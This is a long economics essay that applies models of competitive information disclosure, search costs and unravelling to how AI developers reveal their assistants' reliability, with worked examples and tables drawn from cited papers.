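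Boleslavsky and Cotton's comparison also shows that the pressure to provide informative evidence comes from limited funding. If an organisation has enough money to fund both proposals, each applicant only has to show that its own is good enough, and the evidence is worthless to an organisation that began by doubting both. If it can fund only one, each applicant has to look better than the other, and the organisation gains even though it has less to spend. By the same logic, a firm willing to buy two assistants for two separate jobs would learn less about each than a firm that could afford only one.

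### More rivals, unequal rivals, similar rivals

Au and Kawai extended the analysis to any number of equal senders. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* establishes that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and the growth in disclosure already mentioned is a property of it. Banerjee and colleagues restate the equilibrium for senders who are either good or bad. If *N* assistants each have reliability *r*, and *N* × *r* is at most 1, the share of posteriors at or below *x* is

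(*x* / *Nr*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), for *x* between 0 and *Nr*.

With two assistants, this is again the uniform distribution. User welfare is *N*²*r* / (2*N* − 1), which gives the following figures for captive users when *r* is 0.2.

| Assistants | Highest posterior | Welfare under competition | Welfare under full disclosure | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.200 | 0.200 | – |
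| 2 | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.360 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.488 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.457 | 0.590 | 66% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.672 | 75% |

The last column shows the gain over a single assistant. A captive user does as well with three rivals that use graded disclosure as with two assistants that disclose fully. Part of the improvement down the table comes from having more assistants to choose from, but the rising share of the possible gain reflects greater candour.

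Real assistants differ in reliability. Suppose assistant 1 is reliable for 20% of users and assistant 2 for 10%. If both developers were silent, every captive user would choose assistant 1. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's equilibrium, developer 2 instead reveals to half its users that its assistant will fail them, and copies assistant 1's uniform distribution for the other half, which gets it a quarter of the market. User welfare is 0.233, compared with 0.20 from the better assistant alone and 0.28 under full disclosure. The weaker developer discloses more than the stronger one. *Competition in Information Disclosure* similarly finds that a sender discloses more aggressively when its opponent is stronger. If that carries over to AI, users should expect the most detailed account of failures from the developer of a weaker assistant.

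The theory is weaker when there are several unequal senders. *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an equilibrium may not exist, in which case the model makes no firm prediction.

Assistants may also fail the same users, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar material. In *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information*, Au and Kawai identify one effect of correlation that encourages disclosure and another, the good-news curse, that discourages it, because a sender whose own results look good can expect its rival's to look good as well. As the correlation approaches its maximum, the first effect is stronger and both senders disclose everything. Captive users gain little from this, since if one assistant fails them the other probably will too, but choosy users gain more because they learn when to use neither.

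### Why vaguer reports can lead to better assistants

The analysis so far assumes that reliability is fixed. In Boleslavsky and Cotton's model, schools first invest in teaching quality and then choose how to grade. They invest more when they can grade as they please than when every graduate's ability will be revealed regardless of grades.

Suppose two developers have equally reliable assistants, and one developer raises its assistant's reliability from 0.20 to 0.22. Under full disclosure, its share of captive users rises only from 50% to 51%, because most users find that both assistants fail them and split evenly between the two. Under graded disclosure, shares depend on the ratio of the two reliabilities, so its share rises to about 54.5%, a gain more than four times as large.

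With the cost function in Boleslavsky and Cotton's model, cost rises with the square of reliability. At a cost level where rivals with graded disclosure would each choose a reliability of 0.2, they would each choose only 0.04 under full disclosure. Users would get 0.267 with graded disclosure and about 0.08 with full disclosure. A single developer with only captive users would have no reason to invest.

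The size of this effect depends on users having to pick an assistant. If they can decline every assistant, they reward reliability even under full disclosure, because an assistant gains an adoption for each additional user it serves well. But *Grading Standards and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015), the later version of the work, still supports the general point that evaluators who learn less from grades pay more attention to school quality. Similarly, a user who can't tell which tasks an assistant will get right has more reason to care how good it is overall.

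### How much can holding back cost?

Banerjee and colleagues ask how far competition can fall short of full disclosure in the worst case. Their measure, the *price of anarchy*, is the receiver's welfare under full disclosure divided by her welfare in the worst equilibrium. In the example with two assistants, it is 0.36/0.267, or 1.35.

If all senders have the same distribution of quality and care only about being chosen, the ratio never exceeds 4. With *N* senders, at least one wins no more than 1/*N* of the time. That sender could pool the best 2/*N* of its cases under a single favourable signal. If that signal beat all rivals more than half the time, the sender would win more than 1/*N* overall and so would gain by switching. In any equilibrium, therefore, the best posterior on offer must match or exceed the pooled signal's posterior at least half the time, which gives a lower bound on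 the receiver's welfare.

The bound rises to 22.19 if the senders' quality distributions differ, some senders also care about how good they turn out to be once chosen, and the receiver can choose several. Banerjee and colleagues found cases with many equal senders, each very unlikely to be good, in which the ratio comes close to 2. The worst-case ratio for equal senders is therefore between 2 and 4.

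The ratio compares rivals who hold back with rivals who don't, so none of these numbers measures harm from competition. In the limiting case that produces a ratio of 2, users are far better off than they would be with one assistant.

The bounds also require that quality is never negative, meaning that a bad choice is worth nothing but does no damage. This is a serious restriction for AI assistants, because a wrong answer about a contract can be worse than no answer. Suppose a captive user gains 1 from a reliable assistant and loses 0.35 from an unreliable one. Two rivals with graded disclosure leave her with 0.01, while full disclosure would leave her with 0.136, a ratio of nearly 14. A slightly larger loss could make the ratio arbitrarily large. Competition still helps her, though much less than it could, because a single assistant would leave her with −0.08.

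Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021), in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, study a coarser kind of partial disclosure, which may be closer to how developers use benchmarks. Two firms each choose the difficulty of a single pass-or-fail test and publish the result, and a buyer then tries to pick the better product. Without any tests, she would pick the worse one half the time. When the firms choose their own tests, she picks the worse one 23.1% of the time. If both firms must take the same test, her error rate rises to 25% even with the best such test, because both products often pass or both fail. Her error rate would be lowest, at 16.7%, if she gave one firm a test that a third of products pass and the other a test that two thirds pass.

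Without restrictions, the firms tend to choose tests that are too hard. Banning roughly the hardest fifth of tests reduces the buyer's error rate only slightly, from 23.06% to 22.98%.

### One sender or two in the laboratory

Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested whether a second sender helps in games with human players. They assigned 92 University of Arizona undergraduates to games with one sender and 105 to games with two. Both groups played 30 rounds with changing partners.

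A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and a receiver earned money by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. The sender earned money only if the receiver guessed red. Before anyone knew the colour, the sender picked one of three detectors. One was always right, one gave no signal, and one signalled red for every red ball but also for 20% of blue balls. The receiver saw both the sender's choice of detector and its signal. A computer produced the signals, so senders were committed to the detector they picked, as the theory assumes.

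In the other treatment, a second sender earned money if the receiver guessed blue. He saw the first sender's detector and signal, then picked his own detector, whose noisy option was biased towards blue. Because the senders' interests are opposed, the theory predicts that the first sender will choose the accurate detector. If she chose the noisy one and the second sender countered it as well as he could, the receiver would guess red only 24% of the time, compared with 30% if she chose the accurate one.

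| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct guess, if the receiver made the best use of the signals | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Guesses that were actually correct | 86% | 93% |

Receivers therefore did better with two senders, though the senders disclosed less than the full information that theory predicts. The first sender still picked the noisy detector most often, choosing it 66% of the time without a rival and 18 percentage points less often with one. It chose the accurate detector 10 points more often with a rival, but that difference was not statistically significant.

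Wu and Ye attribute the shortfall to mistakes by those who moved later. After a noisy report of red, the second sender chose the best reply only 56% of the time, and receivers did not always follow the better evidence. First senders ended up earning about as much from the noisy detector as from the accurate one, so they had little reason to give up the noisy one. The pressure on AI assistants to be candid might weaken in a similar way, because it depends on rivals and users noticing vagueness and responding to it. In the experiment, second senders and receivers often failed to do this, even with only three detectors to consider.

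The experiment supports competition less strongly for self-reports than the table suggests. Both senders reported on the same ball, so the second could fill gaps the first left. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the improvement to the second sender's report and 27% to greater candour from the first. When assistants can report only on themselves, a second assistant can't fill the first one's gaps, so the 27% is the more relevant figure.

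### When users pay

Adding subscription prices changes what information is worth. Two assistants that users can't tell apart have to compete on price alone. Once users learn which assistant suits them, each developer can charge more, because some users would pay extra for its assistant rather than use the other.

Suppose each of two assistants is worth between $20 and $60 a month to a user, with every value in that range equally likely and the two values independent. Serving her costs nothing.

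A single developer does best by revealing nothing and charging $40, the assistant's average value to the user. She is willing to pay that, but she gains nothing from the purchase. If two developers both reveal nothing, their products look identical to her, so they undercut each other until the price reaches zero and she keeps the whole $40.

Now suppose both developers disclose fully. At equal prices, each has half the users. If one raises its price by a dollar, it loses about one user in forty, the share who prefer its assistant by less than a dollar. The increase is profitable as long as the extra dollar from half the market exceeds the price lost on one user in forty, which holds until the price reaches $20. The better of the two assistants is worth $46.67 to a user on average, so after paying $20 the user keeps $26.67.

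| | Price | Average value of the assistant chosen | Left for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant, silent | $40 | $40.00 | $0 |
| Two assistants, both silent | $0 | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Two assistants, full disclosure | $20 | $46.67 | $26.67 |

Full disclosure improves the match by $6.67 but raises the price by $20. In *Consumer Information and the Limits to Competition*, Armstrong and Zhou (2022) found that this is typical of markets with two firms, where consumers do nearly as well with no information as they do under the best policy. The best policy gives precise information to consumers with strong preferences and less precise information to those who are close to indifferent. Consumers in the second group sometimes buy the wrong product, but many of them stay close to indifferent, so firms have to cut prices to win them.

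More information doesn't always raise prices, though. Firms do best when few consumers are close to indifferent between products. Armstrong and Zhou show that firms therefore maximise profit by exaggerating the differences between products, while still steering consumers to the one they prefer, rather than by disclosing everything. A merged owner of both assistants in the example could go further by telling each user only which one suits her better and charging $46.67 for either, which would leave her with no surplus.

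Armstrong and Zhou consider a platform or regulator that designs the information for the whole market. In *Competitive Advertising and Pricing* (Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky, 2022), each firm chooses both its price and what to reveal about its own product. With two firms, both disclose fully if high values are at least as common as low ones. The example meets that condition, so competition would lead to full disclosure, the outcome in its last row. Users would be better off if both developers stayed silent, so competition here produces too much disclosure, the reverse of the argument that it produces too little. But users are still $26.67 better off than with a single assistant.

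With more firms, disclosure becomes more precise under a much wider range of conditions. A user with many alternatives probably has a good one, so a firm that leaves her with a middling impression will lose her. It does better to risk full disclosure and win the users it suits best. Hwang and colleagues proved that if values vary continuously, firms always disclose fully once there are enough of them.

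Additional firms also push prices down. In the example, the price under full disclosure is $40 divided by the number of assistants. With three assistants, the user keeps $36.67, less than the $40 she would keep if none disclosed anything. With four she keeps $42, so with four or more she prefers full disclosure. Armstrong and Zhou show more generally that the conflict between a good match and a low price disappears as the number of firms grows.

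When competition does not lead to full disclosure, it can leave users better or worse off. Hwang and colleagues give a family of two-firm examples in which poor matches are more common than good ones. The table applies their formulas to assistants worth between $0 and $100 a month and assumes that everyone subscribes to one of the two.

| | Price, full disclosure | Left for the user | Price, firms choose | Left for the user |
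|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor matches much more common (average value $37.50) | $27.80 | $26.80 | $37.50 | $12.50 |
| Poor matches slightly more common (average value $47.40) | $49.40 | $14.90 | $47.40 | $15.80 |

Partial disclosure affects the price in two ways. It narrows the range of values that users perceive, so the assistants look more alike and prices fall. It also changes how many users are nearly indifferent between them. In the first row, full disclosure would show a large group of users that neither assistant is much good to them. Those users would choose whichever was cheaper, so developers would compete hard for them on price. Partial disclosure breaks up that group, and the price rises by almost $10. In the second row the group is small, so the first effect outweighs the second and users are slightly better off with less information. Hwang and colleagues accordingly warn in their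 journal abstract that requiring firms to provide more information can harm consumers.

If some users would rather subscribe to neither assistant at the going price, exact full disclosure is never an equilibrium. A developer can always gain by blurring the results of users whose values lie just above and just below the price, so that all of them are just willing to pay. A single developer uses the same method on choosy users. Hwang and colleagues find that this blurring makes almost no difference when there are many firms.

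These price effects apply only to people who pay, and Lisa's report put that group at 2.9% of Americans. For someone using a free version, more disclosure can't raise the price, so the earlier calculations without prices are the better guide.

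## Disclosure that users see before choosing, or only after

The calculations so far assume that users can compare every assistant's disclosures at once and for free. This assumption fits published error rates reasonably well, but it fits poorly with how readily an assistant admits doubt in conversation, which users learn only by using it. A disclosure policy is *public* if users know before trying an assistant how much it will tell them about its reliability, and *hidden* if they find out only afterwards.

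Trying another assistant takes time, which economists model as a *search cost*. Suppose the captive user from the earlier examples, for whom each assistant is reliable with probability 0.2, has a search cost of 0.02 per trial. If she expects the next assistant to disclose fully, she should try it if her current one has less than a 0.9 chance of being reliable. At 0.9, trying another gives her a 0.2 chance of gaining 0.1, which is worth 0.02 and only offsets the search cost. If she expects the next assistant to tell her nothing, she should try it only if her current one's chance is below 0.18, which is 0.2 minus the search cost.

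### Hidden policies

Suppose there are many assistants with hidden disclosure policies, and users expect all of them to disclose fully. A user who tries one will stop searching if she becomes 90% sure it will work for her, so its developer gains nothing by making her certain. The developer can instead give the same good report to a few users whom the assistant will fail, so that everyone who gets the report is 90% sure. This raises the share of visitors it keeps from 20% to 22%. It loses no visitors, because users can't see its policy before they try it.

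Every developer has the same incentive, so users learn to expect 0.9 at best. Another trial is then worth less, so their threshold falls to 0.81. Each further round lowers it by another 10%. After sixteen rounds it is below 0.2, and a developer can keep everyone who tries its assistant by revealing nothing. Users stop at the first assistant they try because they expect to learn nothing from the next one, and no developer gains by informing them.

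This is the *informational Diamond paradox*. It is named after the economist Peter Diamond, who showed in 1971 that even a tiny search cost can let competing shops all charge the monopoly price. Au and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Attraction versus Persuasion*, proved the informational version for any number of firms competing at fixed prices and any positive search cost. The proof assumes that the firms' qualities are independent, that firms can disclose as much or as little as they like, and that a user who sees one firm being vague doesn't change her expectations of the others.

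The captive user gets 0.2 minus the cost of one trial, the same as she would with a single assistant. Hidden policies also can't leave users in the earlier mixed market worse off than a single assistant would if disclosure is graded, because a single developer already gave them no more than they would get by ignoring its disclosure.

All-or-nothing disclosure is different because a single developer in that market disclosed everything, and users averaged 0.40. Suppose instead that several rivals have hidden policies and everyone can try a first assistant for free. A developer that stays silent keeps the captive half of its visitors. If it disclosed, it would keep only the 20% for whom its assistant is reliable, and it would attract no new visitors to make up the loss. All the developers can therefore stay silent, in which case users average 0.35.

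When users could compare disclosures before choosing, a third assistant was enough to end the silence. When they see disclosures only after choosing, silence is stable for any number of rivals, as long as the captive share of users exceeds the chance that an assistant is reliable. Full disclosure by everyone is also an equilibrium once there are eight or more rivals. These results come from unpublished calculations. This is the most durable case of harm so far, but it combines two premises that fit together badly, because the policies most likely to be hidden are conversational, and in conversation an assistant can express 60% confidence as easily as 90%.

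### Public policies

Users who can see the policies in advance try the most candid assistant first. A developer therefore has conflicting incentives, because vagueness helps it keep the users who try its assistant, but candour gets them to try it before they settle on a rival. *Attraction versus Persuasion* shows that there is no equilibrium in which all developers choose the same policy of partial disclosure, since any one of them could be very slightly more candid and have users try its assistant first.

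Full disclosure by everyone can be stable. A developer that broke away and said nothing would be the last one users tried, and they would reach it only if every other assistant had failed them. It would then keep them for certain. Hulko and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Information Provision in a Sequential Search Setting*, an early version of the same work, give the condition under which this isn't worthwhile. With *n* assistants of reliability *r*, it is

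(1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 1/*n*.

The left side is the chance that all the others fail, and the right side is the developer's share if it does the same as the others. At a reliability of 0.2, the condition requires at least thirteen assistants. At 0.3 it requires at least seven, and above 0.5 two are enough. The size of the search cost doesn't matter, as long as it is positive and low enough that users still search.

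With fewer assistants, developers randomise how candid they are, so some end up more candid than others. Au and Whitmeyer point to free trials of antivirus software, which ranged from 7 to 30 days, but they call this casual observation and say formal evidence is scarce.

A small search cost can therefore leave users better informed than free comparison would. Two assistants with a reliability of 0.7 give users 0.89 when comparison is free, because each developer withholds some information. With public policies and a small search cost, both disclose fully, and users get 0.91 less the cost of their trials. The gain is slight and disappears once a trial costs more than about 0.015, or 1.5% of what a reliable assistant is worth. Any further increase makes users worse off. At a reliability of 0.2 with five assistants or fewer, a tiny search cost brings no gain.

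Showing users the disclosure before they choose also doesn't help them in the two-assistant game with all-or-nothing disclosure. Captive users would try a candid assistant first, but those it fails would still move on to the rival that discloses nothing. The developers' shares therefore stay the same, and so does the harm to users.

### Hidden prices and advertised prices

The results above hold prices fixed. Whitmeyer (2021), in *Persuasion Produces the (Diamond) Paradox*, also lets firms choose prices and finds that the outcome depends on whether users see those prices before they try any assistant.

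One of his examples shows how strong the incentive to be vague is. A product's price is 0.25, and its value to each buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers expect every firm to disclose fully, and given their search cost, they stop searching only for a product worth at least 0.75 to them. A firm that discloses fully therefore sells to one visitor in four. If it instead tells visitors whose value is above 0.5 only that fact, their average value is 0.75, so they all buy. The firm then sells to half its visitors, which doubles its profit.

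If buyers see neither prices nor disclosure policies before choosing a firm, no firm discloses anything useful, every firm charges the monopoly price, and buyers gain nothing. If firms advertise their prices but not their disclosure policies, they still disclose nothing useful, but the price falls to cost, as it did with the two silent developers in the earlier pricing example. Buyers then keep the whole average value of the product, and having more than two firms doesn't make them better off.

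*Attraction Via Prices and Information* (Au and Whitmeyer, 2024) adds the case in which firms announce both prices and information, and finds that all of them disclose fully and randomise over prices. The table applies these results to assistants, with a reliability of 0.2 and a search cost of 0.02.

| What users see before trying an assistant | Left for the user, two assistants | Left for the user, five assistants |
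|---|---|---|
| Neither prices nor disclosure policies | 0 | 0 |
| Prices only | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Prices and disclosure policies | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A single developer that set its own price would leave the user with nothing, so no row is below the single-assistant benchmark, and the first row equals it. With two assistants, however, the user loses most of what she would keep if only prices were public when disclosure policies are public too. What she keeps is then proportional to the chance that at least two assistants are reliable for her, which is only 4%. She prefers public policies only when there are at least five assistants.

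Au and Whitmeyer show that firms free to choose would all announce their disclosure policies before users choose, because disclosure reduces price competition. So in a market with few paid assistants, developers may volunteer their error rates even though this leaves users worse off than they would be with no disclosure and low prices.

In the same paper, when prices are public and disclosure policies are hidden, the outcome is the same whether or not firms can commit to their policies. The objection that developers can't really commit to candour in conversation therefore matters less than it seems to, because users won't choose an assistant for a commitment they can't see in advance.

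### Some users shop around

Some people enjoy putting the same question to several assistants, and others never open a second one. In *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, Boleslavsky and Krasteva (2026) study a market with both. *Selective* users have no search cost and try everything, while *casual* users face a search cost. Policies are hidden, prices are fixed, and everyone eventually picks something.

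Firms in this model would disclose fully if all users were selective, and the informational Diamond paradox would apply if all were casual. With a mixture, firms disclose partially. They give the same information to users who would otherwise be just dissatisfied enough to leave and to users who would have stayed, so that casual users in both groups stop searching. But this also makes the firm look worse to some selective users who might have chosen it.

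How much firms pool depends on how many there are. In a small market, a casual user who leaves may well return, so firms are willing to tell her when they are a bad match, and she searches further. In a large market, she almost certainly won't return, and only an excellent match will win a selective user anyway, so firms conceal all bad news and casual users stop at the first firm they try.

For example, suppose an assistant's value to a user is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and trying one lowers a casual user's payoff by 0.1. With a very large number of assistants, each one gives the 80% of users it suits least the same lukewarm report, which implies a value of about 0.4, and tells only the other 20% exactly how well it suits them. By Boleslavsky and Krasteva's formulas, casual users stop searching once there are about nineteen assistants if half of all users are casual, or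 three if 90% are.

Boleslavsky and Krasteva conclude that more competition may harm casual users, but they are comparing it with competition among fewer rivals. In a large market a casual user gets the value of one trial (0.4 in the example), the same as she would get from a single assistant, and in a small market she gets more. Selective users keep gaining as a large market grows, although disclosure never becomes complete. Market size also depends on how many assistants each user considers, so someone choosing among the three she has heard of is in a market of three, even if more exist.

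### When the next seller knows where she has been

In all of these models, trying one assistant tells the user only about that assistant. By contrast, *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* (Board and Lu, 2015) considers sellers who all offer the same products, so the buyer learns more about the same question from each trial. This would fit a woman choosing among several companies that resell the same underlying AI model for checking contracts, if she doubts that the model can handle her contract.

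The outcome depends on whether sellers can see what the buyer has already learned. If they can, there is always an equilibrium in which each seller provides only as much information as a monopolist would, and with a single product this is the only equilibrium. A seller can always offer slightly less information than its rivals, because the search cost keeps the buyer from leaving over a small difference. Once she has as much information as a monopolist would give her, the next seller has no reason to tell her more. If she buys only when her posterior reaches 0.5, she gains nothing, just as with the single developer in the first section.

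If a buyer is anonymous, she can leave a seller and collect another independent report as though she were a new customer. When trying another seller takes little effort, she could learn nearly everything from a few such reports, so the first seller has to disclose nearly everything to keep her. Board and Lu prove that there is always an equilibrium that approaches full disclosure as the search cost approaches zero. It is the only equilibrium when there is a single product and the buyer starts out doubtful about it. Anonymity doesn't have this effect when assistants fail independently, because trying a second assistant then gives her no further evidence about the first.

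In an example with a prior of one third and a search cost of 0.05, buyers get 0.3 if all are anonymous and nothing if sellers track all of them. But a tracked buyer among anonymous ones also gets 0.3, because the anonymous buyers already give sellers a reason to be candid. So if anonymity costs anything, everyone paying for it is never an equilibrium.

Sellers can sustain the monopoly level of information without knowing what the buyer has learned, as long as they know which sellers she has already visited. In the published version, Board and Lu (2018) add that coordination among sellers can have the same effect.

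### Free tiers, long contracts and stored histories

A free tier makes an assistant cheaper to try, but the paradox holds at any positive search cost, so cheaper trials alone don't make hidden policies more candid. Free tiers help more if they turn casual users into selective ones who keep several assistants open and compare their answers. In the models, one visit reveals an assistant's policy, but a real user has to check many answers before she knows how often the assistant sounded sure and was wrong. That checking is part of her search cost even when the subscription is free.

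Long contracts make disclosure after signing nearly irrelevant. If switching costs the captive user more than 0.2, she will stay even after learning that her assistant fails at her work, because another assistant is worth only 0.2 to her on average. Only what she learns before signing can then affect her choice, so a company about to buy annual licences has good reason to insist on published error rates or a pilot. Most individual subscribers seem freer to switch, given the turnover that Lisa reported.

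An assistant that remembers a user's past work is hard to leave, which makes her more like a casual user. If she can take the history with her, switching is easier, but the new assistant can see that she has used another assistant and perhaps what she learned there. This is the tracking in Board and Lu's model, and it matters most when the assistants share the same weaknesses. She may then learn more by opening a new account and importing nothing until she has decided.

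## What silence tells users, and what disclosure costs

In most of the models so far, a developer chooses its disclosure policy before it knows how good its assistant is. In practice, developers usually see their test scores before deciding what to publish. They can still withhold the scores, but users may wonder why.

Suppose an assistant is reliable for 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of users, and users think each grade equally likely. The developer knows the grade, can prove it but can't fake it, and wants users to rate the assistant as highly as possible. If developers always stayed silent, users would expect 50%, so a developer with a 60% or 80% assistant would gain by publishing its grade. Users would then take silence to mean 20% or 40%, which averages 30%, so a developer with a 40% assistant would publish too. Only a developer with a 20% assistant would have no reason to publish, so users who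 see no grade would infer 20%.

Economists call this *unravelling*. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces it to papers that Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom wrote between 1978 and 1981. Users' suspicion of silence is enough to make a developer disclose, even without a rival. The woman who adopts only at 0.5 gets the full 0.2 from a single developer that already holds proof of whether its assistant is reliable, whereas she got nothing from one that could commit to the one-in-four policy.

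Unravelling can also end the mutual silence in the drug-company game if each user sees only the results for her own kind of task. The developers in that game commit to silence even towards users their assistants suit. But a developer that already held the results would show them to those users, who make up 20% of the market, and to nobody else. If the other users suspected nothing, it would win that 20% and keep half of the remaining captive users, raising its share from 25% to 40%. In equilibrium, however, users treat silence as a sign of failure. Average welfare is then 0.52, compared with 0.40 under a single assistant, so competition helps users in a market where it harmed them before.

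### Why a developer might stay silent anyway

The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent party may simply have nothing to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has never tested its assistant on the user's kind of task, and it can't prove that it hasn't. Developers with scores of 20% and 40% then both stay silent, and users read silence as

(0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 30%) / 0.75 = 43%.

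A developer whose assistant is 40% reliable gains by staying silent, because users may think it never ran the test. If the chance that it has tested rises to 80%, users expect a silent developer's assistant to be 35% reliable, so this developer publishes its result.

Users are unlikely to believe a developer that claims not to know how reliable its assistant is if they know that testing is cheap. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) credit this point to Matthews and Postlewaite in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*. A large developer could hardly claim never to have run a standard benchmark, but it could plausibly say that it had never tested its assistant on an unusual kind of contract.

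Publishing may also have a cost, which we can measure in percentage points of perceived reliability. If every developer has its results, a cost of 5 points changes nothing in the four-grade example, because the developer with a 40% assistant would still rather publish than have users assume 20%. At 15 points there are two equilibria. If users assume that a silent developer's assistant is 20% reliable, this developer publishes, since 40 − 15 = 25 is better than 20. If they assume 30%, it stays silent, which makes their assumption correct.

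Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that Dye's explanation and the cost explanation are special cases of one model, in which the sender privately knows a random cost of disclosing. In Dye's case, the cost is either zero or infinite. They also show that a positive cost need not stop unravelling, particularly when very bad outcomes are common. When they fitted the model to company earnings forecasts, they found that managers volunteered a good deal of bad news, which the simpler models rule out. A developer that publishes an unflattering score may therefore just have a low disclosure cost.

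### Adding a second source of evidence

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, work out how a second sender changes the first one's decision to disclose. Their senders report on a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether AI can be trusted with a certain kind of contract. One sender could be an AI developer that wants the user to believe it can, and the other a law firm that wants her to believe it can't.

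Each sender independently has some chance of holding evidence, which is a noisy signal of the fact, with noise that is independent of the other sender's. Both senders decide at the same time whether to show or hide any evidence they hold, and they can't falsify it. The developer's payoff is the user's final probability that the answer is yes, and the law firm's is minus that probability. Disclosing also reduces a sender's payoff by *c*. A positive *c* is a *disclosure cost*, and a negative *c* is a *concealment cost*, such as a fine for hiding evidence. If a sender faces both, *c* is the disclosure cost minus the concealment cost.

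We can label each piece of evidence by the probability it would give someone who had seen nothing else. The developer then follows a threshold rule, disclosing everything above some level *t* and hiding the rest. If it is the only sender, the user's belief after silence is

((1 − *p*)π + *pFm*) / (1 − *p* + *pF*),

where π is her prior, *p* is the chance that the developer has evidence, *F* is the chance that such evidence falls below *t*, and *m* is the average of the evidence below *t*. The 43% above comes from the same formula. Unless the developer discloses everything or nothing, it must be indifferent at the threshold, so *t* − *c* equals the belief after silence.

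If disclosing and hiding are both free, adding a second sender does not change how much the first one reveals. When the developer's evidence is exactly at its disclosure threshold, the user forms the same belief whether she sees the evidence or the developer stays silent. Whatever the law firm then shows her leads to the same final belief in both cases, so the developer has no reason to move its threshold. The user is strictly better off with two senders because each reveals as much as it would alone.

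Disclosure costs create a gap between the developer's belief at the threshold and the user's belief after silence. The effect of a rival then follows from the same three economists' earlier theorem that people expect new evidence to move others, on average, towards their own view. Suppose the developer thinks the answer is yes with probability 0.6, and a user who has heard nothing thinks 0.4. If the law firm settled the question, the developer would expect the user to end up at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. If the law firm said nothing, the user would stay at 0.4. The developer would expect less conclusive evidence to leave her in between, say at 0.5 on average.

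Suppose disclosure costs 0.2. On its own, the developer is indifferent, because disclosing yields 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and silence also yields 0.4. With the law firm present, silence yields 0.5, so the developer hides its evidence. Each sender discloses less when the other discloses more, which makes their disclosures *strategic substitutes*.

A concealment cost of 0.2 reverses this. The belief of the developer at the threshold is now 0.4, while that of a user who hears nothing is 0.6. Silence is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the developer, the same as disclosing. If the law firm's evidence lowers the user's belief to 0.5 on average, silence is worth only 0.3, so the developer discloses. The disclosures are then *strategic complements*, and Kartik and colleagues prove that an additional sender always makes the user better off.

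All of this holds whether or not the senders want the same thing. When disclosure is costly, the law firm, which wants a low probability, also expects the rival's evidence to help it after silence, because the gap between its belief and the user's is in the opposite direction. This also means the senders aren't free-riding on each other, since the developer has no use for the law firm's campaign.

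### How much can the extra sender hurt?

In an example from Kartik and colleagues, the user's initial estimate is 0.5 and each sender has evidence 80% of the time. When a sender has evidence, it points to 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, with probabilities of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. Disclosing it lowers the sender's payoff by 0.36. The user chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth.

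| | Evidence disclosed | User's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No sender | none | 0.2500 |
| Developer only | 0.7 and 1 | 0.1864 |
| Developer and law firm | 1 by the developer, 0 by the law firm | 0.1900 |

A lone developer with evidence of 0.7 gets 0.34 by disclosing it and 0.31 by staying silent, so it discloses. When the law firm is also present, the developer gets 0.46 by staying silent, because the user stays at 0.5 unless the law firm can prove her wrong. Both senders therefore withhold their moderately favourable evidence. The user gains the law firm's conclusive evidence but loses the developer's moderate evidence, and ends up slightly worse off.

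This is harm in the strict sense, and it happens with senders whose interests are opposed. But the user's loss rises by only 2%, and that rise requires a disclosure cost of more than a third of the distance between certain disbelief and certain belief. At a slightly higher cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the law firm gives up on disclosing and the developer discloses as if it were alone, so the user's loss falls back to 0.1864. With two senders, a lower disclosure cost can therefore leave the user worse off.

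The result also depends on the senders having separate evidence. If they either had the same test results or both had none, and messages were free, two senders with the same aim would each disclose more than they would alone. Two senders with opposed aims would each disclose less, because a user who hears nothing can't tell which of them is hiding something. If senders can misreport as well as stay silent, *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) finds that adding an opposed second sender helps the receiver as long as misreporting is costly enough for that second sender.

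Costs also matter when senders commit in advance. *When many speak, less is said* (Thieme 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, adds a defender to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor and makes more revealing investigations more expensive. Full disclosure by both sides is no longer an equilibrium, because if one side revealed everything, the other would save money by not investigating. The judge learns less from both sides than from the prosecutor alone, with uncertainty (entropy) falling by an average of 0.024 rather than 0.054.

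However, the judge is right 70% of the time with one sender and 71% with two, so the missing information was worth nothing to him. He would also be right 70% of the time if he acquitted everyone. The two-sender figures are approximate because the prosecutor could still raise his small payoff by about 62% by changing strategy.

### The costs developers face

Testing is the most obvious cost, and it can remain even when the developer already knows how reliable its assistant is. Levin and colleagues describe a drug company that learns one of its drugs also works for a second condition but can't advertise this without expensive trials. Similarly, a developer may be fairly sure from its own records that its assistant handles tax returns well, and still have to pay for a test that outsiders would believe.

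Rivals can also use a detailed account of an assistant's failures to decide which weaknesses to target. *Potential competition and quality disclosure* describes an incumbent that stays silent because information about its quality would encourage a new firm to enter the market. Disclosure could increase the developer's liability too, since a customer who suffers a loss could use a published failure rate to argue that the developer knew of the problem.

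A developer that hides evidence may also lose its reputation or pay a penalty if auditors or whistleblowers later reveal it. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents make concealment riskier in the same way.

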